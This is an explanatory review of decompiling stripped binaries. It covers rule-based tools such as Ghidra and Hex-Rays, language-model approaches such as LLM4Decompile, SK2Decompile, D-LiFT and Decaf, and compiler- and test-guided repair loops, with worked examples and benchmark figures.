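# Large language model decompilation and symbol recovery from stripped binaries

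## What does compiling a program remove, and what can a decompiler recover?

Decompilation translates a compiled program back into something resembling source code. A compiler turns source code, written in a language such as C, into a binary, which is a file of machine instructions and data that a processor can run. Makers of commercial software and firmware mostly ship only the binary, as do malware writers. To look for vulnerabilities in such a program or find out what it does, an analyst must read the machine instructions or rebuild a higher-level version of them.

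Engineers first built decompilers in the 1960s, largely to move programs from one kind of computer to another. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern design to a 1994 doctoral thesis by Cifuentes, which divided the work into stages borrowed from compilers. Hex-Rays, released in 2007 as part of the IDA reverse-engineering suite, made C-like "pseudocode" the usual output. Ghidra, a tool from the US National Security Agency, became open source in 2019 and gave researchers a decompiler of similar quality to build on. Both use hand-written rules. Language models came later, and what they can add depends on what information a binary lacks and how much of it the rules already recover.

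### What compiling and stripping remove

Suppose a shop's program stores each line of an order as a struct, C's term for a record with named fields. This function adds up the total cost:

```c
struct item {
    int price;
    int count;
};

int total_cost(struct item *items, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total += items[i].price * items[i].count;
    return total;
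}
```

On an x86-64 processor, the kind in most PCs, the loop can come down to six instructions (the notes after the semicolons are explanations and do not exist in the binary):

```
again: mov   eax, [rdi+rcx*8]     ; read 4 bytes at position 8 × i
       imul  eax, [rdi+rcx*8+4]   ; multiply by the next 4 bytes
       add   edx, eax             ; add to the running total
       add   rcx, 1               ; i = i + 1
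       cmp   ecx, esi             ; compare i with n
       jl    again                ; if smaller, repeat
```

The binary keeps all of the source's arithmetic but none of its names or keywords. `price` is now the first four bytes of every eight and `count` is the next four, but nothing marks the eight bytes as one record. The `for` loop is now a comparison and a backward jump. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss for data types in general, with a struct becoming loads and stores at numbered offsets. Before compilation proper begins, a preprocessor removes comments and replaces each macro, a named shorthand in C, with its definition. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the binary is therefore identical to one compiled from source with the definitions written out.

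Some names survive an ordinary compile. The compiler lists functions and global variables in a symbol table and, on request, adds debug information that links the instructions to source lines, local variables and types. Stripping deletes both. GNU's *STRIP(1)*, the manual page for the standard Linux tool, describes it as discarding all symbols, with an option to remove only the debug information. Vendors strip programs to make the files smaller and to hide how the software works.

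Stripping leaves one symbol table in place, which holds the names of functions the program uses from shared libraries, such as `printf`. O'Reilly's *ELF symbols* distinguishes this table from the larger one that also covers the program's own functions, and a reply on the Sourceware bug tracker confirms that `strip` should leave the smaller table alone. A stripped binary therefore still shows a call to `printf` by name, but not the name of the function that makes the call. Text that the program prints also survives, because the program needs it to run.

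Running the compiler backwards cannot recover the lost information. The compiler would emit the same instructions if the fields were named `width` and `height` and the function `total_area`. It can also emit them for a plain array of integers with prices in the even positions and counts in the odd ones, or for a `while` loop instead of the `for`. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call compilation many-to-one because several sources can produce the same binary, so the binary does not determine which one the programmer wrote. The rest of the program may make one reading more likely. If a caller prints the result after the words "Total due", prices are a better guess than areas. Language models are useful in this field mostly because they can make such guesses, which are based on how programmers usually write.

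### How a rule-based decompiler works

Ghidra's *Decompiler Analysis Engine* documentation lists fifteen steps from an address in the binary to finished C text. These steps fall into a few larger tasks, and compiler optimisation interferes with some of these tasks far more than with others. Optimisation levels range from O0, which hardly transforms the code, to O3, which transforms it heavily.

Decompilation starts with disassembly. A loader finds the code within the file, and a disassembler decodes its bytes into instructions and looks for the points where functions begin. Ghidra then follows the instructions from a function's entry point, through every jump, until each path reaches a return. Inlining can hide a function from this process, because the compiler copies the function's body into the caller in place of the call and often keeps no separate copy. If no separate copy of `total_cost`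 remains, it has no entry point to find, and its loop appears inside a longer function. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes learned tools that try to identify inlined code. One of them, FUNCRE, loses accuracy when several functions are inlined into the same region.

The next step is lifting, which translates a particular processor's instructions into a common intermediate language. Ghidra uses p-code, whose operations are very small; Ghidra's *Decompiler Concepts* lists LOAD, INT_ADD and INT_MULT among them. The second instruction of the loop above becomes a multiplication of the counter by eight, two additions, a load and another multiplication. Optimisation matters least at this stage, because the decompiler translates one instruction at a time. The exceptions are instructions that Ghidra's processor description does not model,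 which become named black boxes that later steps cannot simplify.

The decompiler then divides the p-code into basic blocks, which are runs of operations with no jumps inside, and links them in a control-flow graph that records which block can follow which. To track values through the graph, it gives every write to a register or memory location its own version of the variable, which is called static single assignment form. It can then discard results that nothing uses, such as the status flags that many arithmetic instructions set as a side effect. Next, it applies a long list of rewriting rules that combine small operations into expressions and undo some compiler tricks, such as replacing division with multiplication. Afterwards it merges the versions into a manageable number of variables, though some of these merges are speculative.

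Variables are harder to track in optimised code. One register may hold a pointer at the start of a function and an integer at the end. Zheng and colleagues also describe code that doesn't use a fixed reference point on the stack, the memory area for local variables. The same variable may then be at offset 16 in one place and offset 24 in another, and a tool can mistake it for two variables.

Control-flow structuring turns the graph into loops, conditionals and switches. In the example, the only backward jump becomes a loop. Jumps that don't fit these patterns stay in the output as `goto` statements, and optimisation produces many of them. SAILR, a system that Abusabha and Hwang review, recognises the traces of particular compiler transformations and reverses them, but keeps any `goto` that the programmer may have intended.

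Loop unrolling changes the structure of the code more drastically. The compiler repeats the loop body several times per pass to save on jumps. *SLaDe* (Armengol-Estapé, Woodruff and colleagues, 2023) shows a short loop that adds a constant to an array. GCC at O3 compiled it into 55 lines of assembly, with multiple loops and vector instructions that process several numbers at once. Ghidra decompiled this correctly, but followed the assembly so literally that its output bore little resemblance to the source. As early as 2007, *A Decompilation Approach to Partitioning Software for Microprocessor/FPGA Platforms* used "loop rerolling" to identify unrolled loops and turn them back into compact loops.

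A decompiler can infer many types from how the program uses each value. A value used as an address is probably a pointer, a value in a floating-point instruction is a floating-point number, and an argument to a known library function has the type that function expects. Structs are much harder to recover, even from code that the compiler has barely optimised. Zheng and colleagues compile a small program that sets the two fields of a struct called `Point`, and the Hex-Rays decompiler shows them as two unrelated variables, `v8` and `v9`. Hex-Rays states that its decompiler, as of version 8.1, does not attempt full type recovery, and gives an example of an "array" that mixes integers with pointers and so was more likely a struct.

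Ghidra similarly does not infer structs by itself when it analyses a function, though a user can tell it to create one, according to its *Program Annotations Affecting the Decompiler*. Loop unrolling also obscures the regular pattern of memory accesses that would reveal the layout. *Superset Decompilation* (2026) describes a system that does infer structs, using accesses at several offsets from one pointer, and that keeps alternative C interpretations of the same code as decompilation proceeds.

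Finally the decompiler settles the function's parameters, adds type conversions, makes up names and prints C. For a stripped build of `total_cost`, the result looks roughly like this:

```c
int FUN_00101149(int *param_1, int param_2)
{
  int iVar1;
  int iVar2;

  iVar1 = 0;
  for (iVar2 = 0; iVar2 < param_2; iVar2 = iVar2 + 1) {
    iVar1 = iVar1 + param_1[iVar2 * 2] * param_1[iVar2 * 2 + 1];
  }
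  return iVar1;
}
```

Ghidra forms a default function name from the prefix `FUN_` and the function's address. Its variable names use `iVar` for a signed integer, `uVar` for an unsigned one and `param_` for an argument (Asjad, 2026, *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*). When Ghidra can determine only a value's size, it prints a placeholder type such as `undefined4`, for four bytes.

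In the pseudocode, the struct has become an array of integers with a stride of two. An `int` takes four bytes, so each eight-byte item covers two positions, and item *i* has its price at position 2*i* and its count at 2*i* + 1. A more heavily optimised build may have no counter, only a pointer that moves eight bytes per pass, and the pseudocode would then be a `do … while` loop around `param_1 = param_1 + 2`. In both versions an analyst can see what the code computes but has to work out its purpose separately. This awkward output is still useful because, as *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) observes, placeholder types, synthetic names, raw offsets and `goto` statements show which points the analysis left unresolved.

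### What counts as recovering the source

"Recovering the source" can mean at least five different things, and the same output can succeed at some of them and fail at others.

| Goal | What it requires | The pseudocode above |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A person can follow the code | Partly: the loop is clear, its purpose is not |
| Compilable | A C compiler accepts it | Yes, but placeholder types stop much real pseudocode from compiling |
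| Same behaviour | It does what the original does on every input | Yes |
| Same bytes | Compiling it reproduces the original binary exactly | Possibly, with the same compiler and settings |
| Same names and types | They match the programmer's own | No |

The readability of decompiled code can be a poor guide to whether it behaves like the original. Liu and colleagues ran several decompilers on a function that checks five signed integers in turn and reports the first that is not positive. The open-source binary-analysis framework angr produced a tidy chain of conditions that was easier to follow than the original, but it made the parameters unsigned, so the code wrongly treated negative numbers as large positive ones. Ghidra's version contained odd expressions such as `return (0 < e) + 4` but gave the right answer every time. Across the five decompilers in that study, binaries compiled at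 the O3 optimisation level led to the least readable code and also to the code that most often behaved like the original.

It is also difficult to establish that two programs behave the same. No general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on all inputs, so Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, like most who came after them, compare results on a finite set of inputs. Papers in this area often report recompilability, the share of recovered functions or programs that a compiler accepts, and re-executability, the share that compile and also pass a fixed set of tests. Code can pass those tests and still behave differently from the binary on other inputs. Behavioural agreement here is therefore a stricter measure, which requires the recovered code to do what the original does on every input compared, including inputs outside the fixed tests.

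Matching decompilation means writing source code that compiles to exactly the original binary, which would show that the two programs behave the same way. Abusabha and Hwang describe a system, Decompetition, that defines a perfect result as such a match. Even a perfect match does not reveal the original names, since `total_cost` and `total_area` compile to the same instructions.

An end-to-end model is a language model that writes C directly from assembly. A refinement model rewrites the pseudocode produced by a rule-based decompiler. Either might restore `FUN_00101149` to a function over priced items, or turn it into an equally fluent one over rectangles. Kohli and colleagues warn that a model can also produce C that looks flawless but behaves subtly differently from the binary. Researchers have mostly applied learned methods where the binary retains the least information. Of the 394 primary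 studies that Shimane and colleagues classified, 277 use no learned model as their central mechanism, and these make up most of the work on lifting and control-flow structuring. The studies that do rely on learned models mostly recover names, refine pseudocode or translate end to end.

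## How are language models trained to turn machine code into C?

Language models learn to decompile by training on pairs. Each pair matches a function's original source with either its machine code, written out as assembly, or its pseudocode. Anyone can make such pairs by compiling public code. Deciding what counts as a good answer is harder, because many other sources compile to the same binary as the original.

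### Early systems

Researchers trained neural networks to decompile programs several years before large language models were common. An early example was Coda, which Fu, Chen and colleagues presented in *A Neural-based Program Decompiler* (2019). Its networks took up only about 10 megabytes, and it recovered an average of 82% of the programs in their tests, while the decompilers they compared it with recovered 0%. Even on very short programs, though, a wrong answer could look right. In one of the paper's examples, a function sets `b` to the logarithm of `c` and then loops while `b` is less than `a`. Coda's version loops while `b` is less than `c`, and it never ends because a number's logarithm is always smaller than the number.

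SLaDe, the 2023 system by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, combined a small language model with program analysis that inferred types. LLM4Decompile superseded such purpose-built models in 2024. Its developers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model that could already write code, by continuing its training on decompilation examples. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) lists LLM4Decompile as the first open-source series of large language models for the task, with sizes from 1.3 to 33 billion parameters. The end-to-end version takes x86-64 assembly, and the refinement version takes Ghidra's pseudocode. Newer systems outperform LLM4Decompile, but several, including SK2Decompile, CoDe-R and Decaf, started from its weights.

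### Making the training pairs

Most public projects depend on other software and fail to build automatically, so the people who built some early datasets compiled functions one at a time and invented any missing definitions. *Decompile-Bench* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hardware-device struct whose only field is an integer called `dummy`. A model has little chance of learning about real data structures from such code.

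For Decompile-Bench, Tan and colleagues built 3,961 whole C and C++ projects from GitHub at each of four optimisation levels. They modified the Clang compiler so that it always used the chosen level and added debug information. When a project was missing a library it needed, a script queried GPT for installation instructions.

Tan and colleagues then had to match each function in the binaries with its source. Debug information alone is not enough because of inlining. If the compiler inlines `total_cost` into `print_invoice`, the debug information links the machine code of `print_invoice` to source lines from both functions. Tan and colleagues look up the complete source function around each linked line, then pick the function that accounts for the most lines. In this case, the machine code might contain the loop from `total_cost` while the source paired with it only calls `total_cost`, and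 a model would have to learn to undo the inlining.

This process produced about 100 million pairs from about 5 million source functions, and Tan and colleagues kept two million of the pairs. They first removed functions defined outside the project, mostly trivial helpers from system headers, which made up 45% of the total. They also removed repeats within a single binary, which made up about another 20%. In one case, the compiler had turned one C++ template into 17 functions. Removing near-duplicates across binaries eliminated a further 32%.

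To test the data, they trained the 1.3-billion-parameter end-to-end version of LLM4Decompile on a tenth of it, about 200,000 pairs, and on equal amounts of other data. The tests came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python programming problems that they translated into C and C++. The table gives average re-executability across the four optimisation levels.

| Additional training data | HumanEval | MBPP |
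|---|---|---|
| None | 16.22% | 20.54% |
| ExeBench, an older dataset that LLM4Decompile had already trained on | 16.78% | 20.20% |
| Decompile-Bench before filtering | 15.86% | 18.17% |
| Decompile-Bench after filtering | 20.89% | 24.93% |

Training on unfiltered pairs from real code made the model slightly worse. The filtered pairs raised its score by four to five points, which put it ahead of IDA's pseudocode, though only narrowly on MBPP, where IDA scored 24.49%.

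Scores like these are hard to compare between papers. Tan and colleagues report 13.57% for Ghidra's pseudocode on HumanEval, while *ReF Decompile* (2025) reports 20.12%, presumably because the two teams prepared the code differently.

### What the next-token loss rewards

Most decompilation models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of one. The model takes the machine code or pseudocode, *x*, along with the beginning of the original source, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

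```
loss = − Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)
```

Here *yₜ* is the *t*-th token of the source, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what the programmer wrote.

Suppose a model is writing `total_cost` and reaches the comparison `i < n`. It gives the correct `<` a probability of 0.9 and most of the remainder to `<=`, so that token adds about 0.11 to the loss, using natural logarithms. Earlier, it gave the variable name `total` a probability of only 0.2, because `sum` and `result` seemed just as likely, which added about 1.61. The name contributes about fifteen times as much as the comparison, although only a mistake in the comparison would change what the function does. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* makes the same criticism more generally, that the loss rewards resemblance to the reference and does not measure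 behaviour.

The loss also penalises a model for writing C that is as correct as the reference source but differs from it. *D-LiFT* (Zou, Cai et al., 2025) shows two C programs of about 300 characters each that GCC compiles to the same binary at O2, although they are 74 single-character edits apart.

A model trained in this way can write fluent C with a crucial detail missing. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a function that splits a number into two factors. LLM4Decompile's version is easy to read but leaves out the check that the factors multiply to the right number, so given 7 it returns 3 and 2, while the original returns 7 and 1. Ghidra's version is harder to read but correct. Similarly, after the model was trained on the unfiltered Decompile-Bench data, its HumanEval output resembled the original source slightly more closely but passed the tests slightly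 less often.

Nova, an end-to-end model that also builds on DeepSeek-Coder, keeps the next-token loss and adds two techniques for assembly. One, hierarchical attention, addresses what *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) calls assembly's low information density, meaning that it takes many tokens to express very little. In an ordinary language model, attention lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Nova's version first combines the tokens of each instruction into a summary and then relates the summaries to one another. The loop in `total_cost` becomes six units, one for each instruction, instead of several dozen separate tokens.

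The other technique is contrastive training. The model represents each function as a vector, a list of numbers, and an extra loss term pushes the vectors for a function's source and its assembly closer together, and those for different functions further apart. According to *ASAP* (2026), Nova also has a contrastive loss for the order of the optimisation levels, so the O0 version of `total_cost` should end up nearer to the O1 version than to the O3 version. *C-ing Clearly* (2025) notes that Nova also works well for tasks other than decompilation. At decompilation, it now scores lower than newer models of the same size. *CoDe-R* (Zhang and Li, 2026) lists its HumanEval re-executability as 25.17% with 1.3 billion parameters and 34.36% with 6.7 billion, against 44.82% for the 1.3-billion-parameter refinement version of LLM4Decompile.

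### SK2Decompile: structure first, then names

One response to the trouble with names is to separate them from everything else. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SK2Decompile*, use two models in sequence. The first takes IDA's pseudocode and writes a "skeleton", which is C code with the original structure but placeholder names. For `total_cost`, the ideal skeleton would look like this:

```c
int func1(struct type1 *var1, int var2) {
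    int var3 = 0;
    for (int var4 = 0; var4 < var2; var4++)
        var3 += var1[var4].field1 * var1[var4].field2;
    return var3;
}
```

The second model replaces the placeholders with meaningful names. The training data for both models is easy to make, because a script can parse the original source and replace its names with placeholders. The script keeps any name that also appears in the pseudocode, such as `int` or the library function `memcpy`.

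In terms of probability, the method relies on this approximation:

```
P(source | pseudocode) ≈ Σ P(source | skeleton) × P(skeleton | pseudocode)
```

The sum is over possible skeletons. The naming model does not receive the pseudocode, on the assumption that a good skeleton contains everything useful for choosing names. This simplifies the naming task, but the model cannot correct mistakes in the skeleton.

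Both models started from the 6.7-billion-parameter LLM4Decompile and trained on about 5 million examples with the next-token loss. Tan and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. Their method, GRPO, generates several answers to the same input and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. For the structure model, the reward is:

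```
reward = 0                          if the skeleton does not compile
reward = 1 + |G ∩ R| / |G ∪ R|      if it does
```

*G* is the set of placeholders in the generated skeleton, and *R* is the set in the reference. The fraction is their Jaccard overlap, the number of placeholders in both sets divided by the number in either. The compiler also receives the reference's header, so the model does not have to supply every definition.

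The reference skeleton above has eight placeholders: one function, one type, two fields and four variables. Four possible answers would score as follows, assuming that the second compiles with the header supplied:

| Generated skeleton | Overlap | Reward | Correct behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 8/8 | 2 | Yes |
| Treats the items as a plain array of integers, so has no type or field names | 5/8 | 1.625 | Yes |
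| Identical, except that it adds price and count instead of multiplying them | 8/8 | 2 | No |
| Identical, except for a missing semicolon | – | 0 | No |

The reward penalises the missing semicolon, which the next-token loss might count as only a small error. It also favours recovering the struct. But the function that adds instead of multiplying gets the maximum score, higher than a correct one. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* objects that no part of the reward checks behaviour on any new input. Tan and colleagues considered using unit tests, but judged that writing them and recreating the environments that real programs need would often be too complex and costly.

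The naming model has its own reward, which is the cosine similarity between a vector for the generated code and a vector for the original source. A separate model produces both vectors, and the similarity is highest when they point in the same direction. The naming model can therefore get credit for a name like `sum_prices` even if the programmer wrote `total_cost`.

Tan and colleagues compared the system with GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and with Idioms, which predicts type definitions along with the code. The first three columns give re-executability, and the last gives a readability index for functions from GitHub projects created in 2025.

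| | HumanEval, average | HumanEval, O3 | MBPP, average | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK2Decompile | 69.00% | 57.52% | 59.63% | 74.99 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.75% | 49.56% | 47.23% | 28.95 |
| LLM4Decompile | 41.71% | 28.32% | 43.05% | 47.95 |
| Idioms | 29.81% | 10.62% | 24.01% | 57.97 |

The 21.6% improvement over GPT-5-mini reported in SK2Decompile's abstract is relative, and the absolute gain is about 12 percentage points. The names improved much less than the structure. When GPT-5-mini rated the names out of five, SK2Decompile's scored 4.24 on HumanEval and GPT-5-mini's own scored 4.23. On the GitHub functions, the scores were 3.06 and 2.87.

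Splitting the task seems to have helped more than the rewards did. A single model trained on the same data to go straight from pseudocode to source scored 54.86% on HumanEval. Two models without reinforcement learning scored 63.75%, and adding it raised the score to 69.00%. The compilation reward ignores behaviour, but it probably still raises re-executability because code that does not compile cannot pass any tests. The system does less well on functions from real projects. Kohli and colleagues measured 39% re-executability on x86-64, though they gave it pseudocode from Ghidra and it had trained on pseudocode from IDA.

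### Explanations, quality rewards and search

Zhang and Li's CoDe-R is a 1.3-billion-parameter refinement model that learns to predict source code from pseudocode and a rationale, a short comment on the pseudocode that gives the function's name and purpose. A separate model, Qwen3, writes the rationale. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss. When decompiling, CoDe-R writes one version with the rationale and one without. The system compiles both and compares the resulting assembly with the original. It keeps the version with the rationale if that version compiles and its assembly matches the original at least as well as the other's.

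CoDe-R passed 50.00% of 656 HumanEval tests (164 problems at four optimisation levels), up from 44.82% for the LLM4Decompile model it started from, a gain of 34 tests. Additional training, which may itself have benefited from the rationales, added 19 tests and raised the score to 47.71% without a rationale. Using a rationale directly added only 4 more, for a score of 48.32%. Choosing between the versions with and without a rationale added the remaining 11.

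In the paper's main example, a compiler computes the absolute value of a floating-point number by clearing one bit, which Ghidra shows as an obscure operation on an unnamed constant. The older model copied the expression and its code did not compile, whereas CoDe-R correctly wrote `fabsf`, C's absolute-value function. But Zhang and Li prompted Qwen3 to look for exactly this pattern when generating the rationale, so the example is little evidence of how well CoDe-R handles patterns they did not anticipate.

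D-LiFT uses reinforcement learning to prevent a refinement model from making correct code wrong. Zou and colleagues found that, on average across the language models they tested, 44.2% of functions that were accurate in Ghidra's output became inaccurate after a model rewrote them. For LLM4Decompile, the figure was 93.2%. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote a function that checked for error code `0x16` and replaced the code with `EBUSY`, the name for error 16. But `0x16` is hexadecimal for 22, which means an invalid argument.

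D-LiFT's reward, D-Score, has three stages. A compiler first checks the code's syntax. Symbolic execution, which runs code on unknowns instead of particular values, then compares the function's behaviour with that of the original binary. Only code that passes both checks is scored for readability. Because the comparison is with the binary, the code does not have to match one particular source to be rewarded. During decompilation, D-LiFT also uses D-Score to choose between the outputs of Ghidra, the original language model and the trained model, so it can fall back on Ghidra's if neither model's is good enough.

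Zou and colleagues tested D-LiFT on two collections of standard Linux tools, coreutils and util-linux. D-LiFT improved 68.2% of the functions that Ghidra had decompiled accurately. The trained model produced the better version for 47.3% and the original language model for 20.9%. These figures use D-Score, the measure that guided the training, so they show that the training achieved its target but are not independent evidence that people would find the code easier to use.

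Other teams reward models for passing tests. *RlDecompiler* (Su, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines four measures in its reward: correct syntax, similarity to the structure of the source, successful compilation and test results. Its end-to-end models reached 27.96% re-executability with 1.3 billion parameters and 40.70% with 3 billion. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) scores kinds of failure differently. Code that does not compile scores −1, a crash or other runtime error −0.6, wrong output −0.3 and a pass on every test 1. The version of `total_cost` that adds instead of multiplying would score −0.3 if any test exposed the error, while the correct version with a plain array would score 1. Such rewards can miss errors that the tests don't catch, and they require code that can run in isolation.

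Decaf uses search instead of reinforcement learning. Shypula and colleagues fine-tuned the 22-billion-parameter LLM4Decompile on more than a million stripped functions, and trained it to declare any types, functions and global variables that its code uses. On stripped ExeBench functions compiled at O2, this raised the share that passed their tests from 24.0% to 59.1%. The share was lower, at 53.8%, when the binaries still had their symbols. Shypula and colleagues suspect that the model was relying on function names instead of the code itself.

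They then had the model write 32 versions of each function, discarded those that did not compile, and used a second model to judge which one's assembly was most likely to be equivalent to the original's. This raised the pass rate to 83.9%, close to the 88.3% that perfect selection would have achieved. Picking the version whose compiled bytes differed least from the original reached 81.1%, so most of the gain came from compiling and comparing, and the second model added less than three points. Both approaches assume that the analyst can identify the original compiler.

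Ghidra did nearly as well as Decaf on the same tests once Shypula and colleagues fixed how it exports code. Ghidra's ordinary output passed only 34.2% of the time, largely because it lacked declarations for the types and functions it used. Adding them raised the pass rate to 80.3% without any language model. Decaf has a clearer advantage in how closely its code resembles the original source. Its text differed from the source by 55.5% on average, compared with 70.7% for Ghidra.

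### Assembly or pseudocode as the input

An end-to-end model takes machine instructions directly as input, so a decompiler's mistakes cannot affect it. But it has to learn what a decompiler's rules already cover, such as which jumps form a loop and which registers hold a function's arguments, and these details differ between processors. A refinement model takes pseudocode in which the decompiler has already worked out these details, and which looks much the same for every processor.

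LLM4Decompile exists in both versions, so it offers a fairly direct comparison. Kohli and colleagues tested them on binaries for nine processor architectures, and measured these re-executability rates on four of them:

| Processor | From assembly | From Ghidra's pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | 22% | 32% |
| x86-32 | 0% | 33% |
| AArch64 (64-bit Arm) | 4% | 29% |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | 5% | 13% |

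The end-to-end version was trained on x86-64 assembly and failed almost completely on anything else. Training explains only part of the gap. Kohli and colleagues also gave general-purpose models the same x86-64 functions as raw bytes, assembly, Ghidra's p-code and pseudocode. Pseudocode gave the best results on every measure.

End-to-end models can do better on x86-64 when they are given more than plain assembly. CodeInverter, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that also takes the control-flow graph as input, scored 48.32% in Zhang and Li's comparison, just behind CoDe-R. RlDecompiler adds strings and numerical constants from elsewhere in the binary, which the function's instructions refer to only by address. In Kohli and colleagues' tests, similar data improved results by more than 20% where it was available, but only a fifth of the functions had any.

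A model that works from pseudocode inherits the decompiler's errors. In Zou and colleagues' tests, language models improved 86.2% of the functions that Ghidra had decompiled accurately, but only 8.02% of those it had got wrong. Zhang and Li likewise warn that refinement models perform poorly when the decompiler has recovered the control flow incorrectly, which is common at O3. They present CoDe-R as a way to avoid this problem, but it also starts from Ghidra's pseudocode. The system in *ASAP* takes pseudocode as its main input and adds a compressed representation of the assembly, so the model can check the pseudocode against it.

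Specialised training may also matter less than it did when LLM4Decompile appeared. In Zhang and Li's comparison, the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3 scored 44.82%, the same as the far smaller LLM4Decompile model that CoDe-R started from. Kohli and colleagues found that, working from pseudocode, methods built around an off-the-shelf model did about as well as fine-tuned models and much better than models trained to work from assembly.

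## How do language models repair decompiler output until it compiles and runs?

Most of the systems described so far generate one answer, or generate several and pick the best. In a repair loop, the model instead receives feedback on what is wrong with its code and revises it. The feedback comes from ordinary tools such as compilers and debuggers, so most repair systems use a general-purpose model with no extra training.

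### The steps of the loop

Take the pseudocode for `total_cost`, and suppose that Ghidra has printed the type of `param_1` as `undefined4 *`. A typical loop works like this:

1. The system gives the pseudocode to a C compiler, which rejects `undefined4` as an unknown type.
2. The model receives the code and the error message, and changes the type to `int`. These two steps repeat until the code compiles.
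3. The system runs the new code and the original binary on the same inputs and compares the results.
4. If the results differ, the model receives the input and both outputs, and revises the code. The revision goes back to the compiler, because an edit can break something that used to work.
5. The loop stops when the code passes every check or when the budget of attempts runs out.

The inputs in step 3 determine which wrong results the loop can catch. Suppose the model's code adds each item's price and count instead of multiplying them, and the only test is an order for two items, one with price 3 and count 2 and the other with price 5 and count 1. The original returns 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. The faulty version returns 3 + 2 + 5 + 1, which is also 11, so the loop accepts it. An order for one item with price 4 and count 3 would expose the mistake, because the original would return 12 and the faulty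 version would return 7.

Different kinds of feedback catch different mistakes:

| Feedback | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler errors | Bad syntax, missing declarations, conflicting types | Valid C that does the wrong thing |
| Memory-error reports | Reads or writes outside a variable's memory during a run | Wrong results without such an access |
| Test results | An input that gives the wrong output | The cause, and errors on other inputs |
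| Execution traces | Where two runs start to differ | Code that the run does not reach |
| Fuzzing against the original | New inputs that give different outputs | Differences that very few inputs trigger |
| Symbolic comparison | Differences on rare inputs | Unexplored paths and anything outside its model of the program |

### Compiler feedback

DeGPT, a system from 2024, used a language model mainly to make pseudocode easier to read. The model played three roles. As referee it decided what kinds of improvement the code needed, as advisor it turned these into instructions, and as operator it made the edits. DeGPT then compared snippets of the code before and after each edit, and rejected edits that changed what a snippet computed. This check could not correct mistakes already in the pseudocode, and DeGPT did not use a compiler to guide its edits. *PCodeTrans* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2026)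 tested DeGPT on the coreutils programs and found that 48.29% of the functions in DeGPT's output compiled and passed the tests, compared with 52.00% for Ghidra's own output.

*Refining Decompiled C Code with Large Language Models* (2023) presented DecGPT, which uses a two-stage loop. It returns compiler errors to the model until the code compiles, then runs the program on test cases with AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that adds checks for invalid memory accesses, and returns any errors it reports. DecLLM (2025) follows the same basic loop and also uses fuzzing to look for inconsistent behaviour. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it repaired at most about 70% of the outputs that had failed to compile. Cui and colleagues argue that DecLLM's main weakness is that it repairs a whole file at once, so an error in one function can appear as a failure in another.

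Much of the work of getting pseudocode to compile does not require a language model, as with Ghidra's output in the Decaf tests. Cui and colleagues found that only 0.19% of Hex-Rays functions from stripped coreutils binaries compiled on their own. Their system raised the share to 61.68% by adding type definitions, declarations of called functions and global variables, all extracted automatically from the binary. The declarations of called functions made the largest difference. Compiler-guided repair by GPT-5.1 then raised the share to 99.12%.

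Additional rounds of repair eventually add little. For CODEFUSE-DEBENCH, Liu and colleagues recorded 9,066 attempts to repair whole programs, each guided only by compiler and linker errors and limited to 50 rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first 15 rounds, and after round 30 each additional five rounds raised the success rate by less than two percentage points. In the failed runs they checked by hand, the model either kept reintroducing errors it had recently fixed or made no progress at all. The best combination of decompiler and model matched the original program's printed output exactly in only 1.2% of cases. Exact matches were difficult because each program bundled about 30 test functions and one mistake could spoil the match, but including partial matches raised the total to only 22.3%.

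### Adding test results

*Constraint-Guided Multi-Agent Decompilation for Executable Binary Recovery* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent4Decompile, which checks syntax, compilation and test results in that order. Each level has its own separately prompted agent to handle failures. The first two agents receive up to 500 characters of compiler messages. The third receives a checklist of common mistakes, such as confusing signed and unsigned numbers, and up to two failing tests with their expected and actual outputs. The agents have no record of earlier attempts, which keeps the prompts short but means an agent can repeat a failed fix.

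Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 1,641 binaries, nearly all from ExeBench. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 and pseudocode from three decompilers. The table shows re-executability before and after repair. The "before" figures are averages over the four optimisation levels.

| Decompiler | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 23.8% | 46.0% |
| angr | 27.0% | 40.9% |
| RetDec | 18.2% | 39.9% |

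The gains are therefore about 14 to 22 percentage points. The abstract's range of 18 to 28 comes from a smaller set of 157 binaries.

On the smaller set, Zhang and colleagues also tried repair with only syntax and compiler feedback. All of the code compiled, but only 32% to 42% of it passed the tests. Adding test feedback raised the pass rates by 8 to 10 percentage points. RetDec's output shows that compiling is a weak check of correctness. Before any repair, 98.7% of it compiled, partly because RetDec gives almost every value the same 64-bit integer type, but only 25.5% passed the tests.

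As in the D-LiFT study, a single unchecked rewrite can make decompiler output worse. When DeepSeek rewrote Ghidra's output from the O3 binaries in this set once, the pass rate fell from 27.5% to 22.5%, whereas the full loop raised it to 45.0%.

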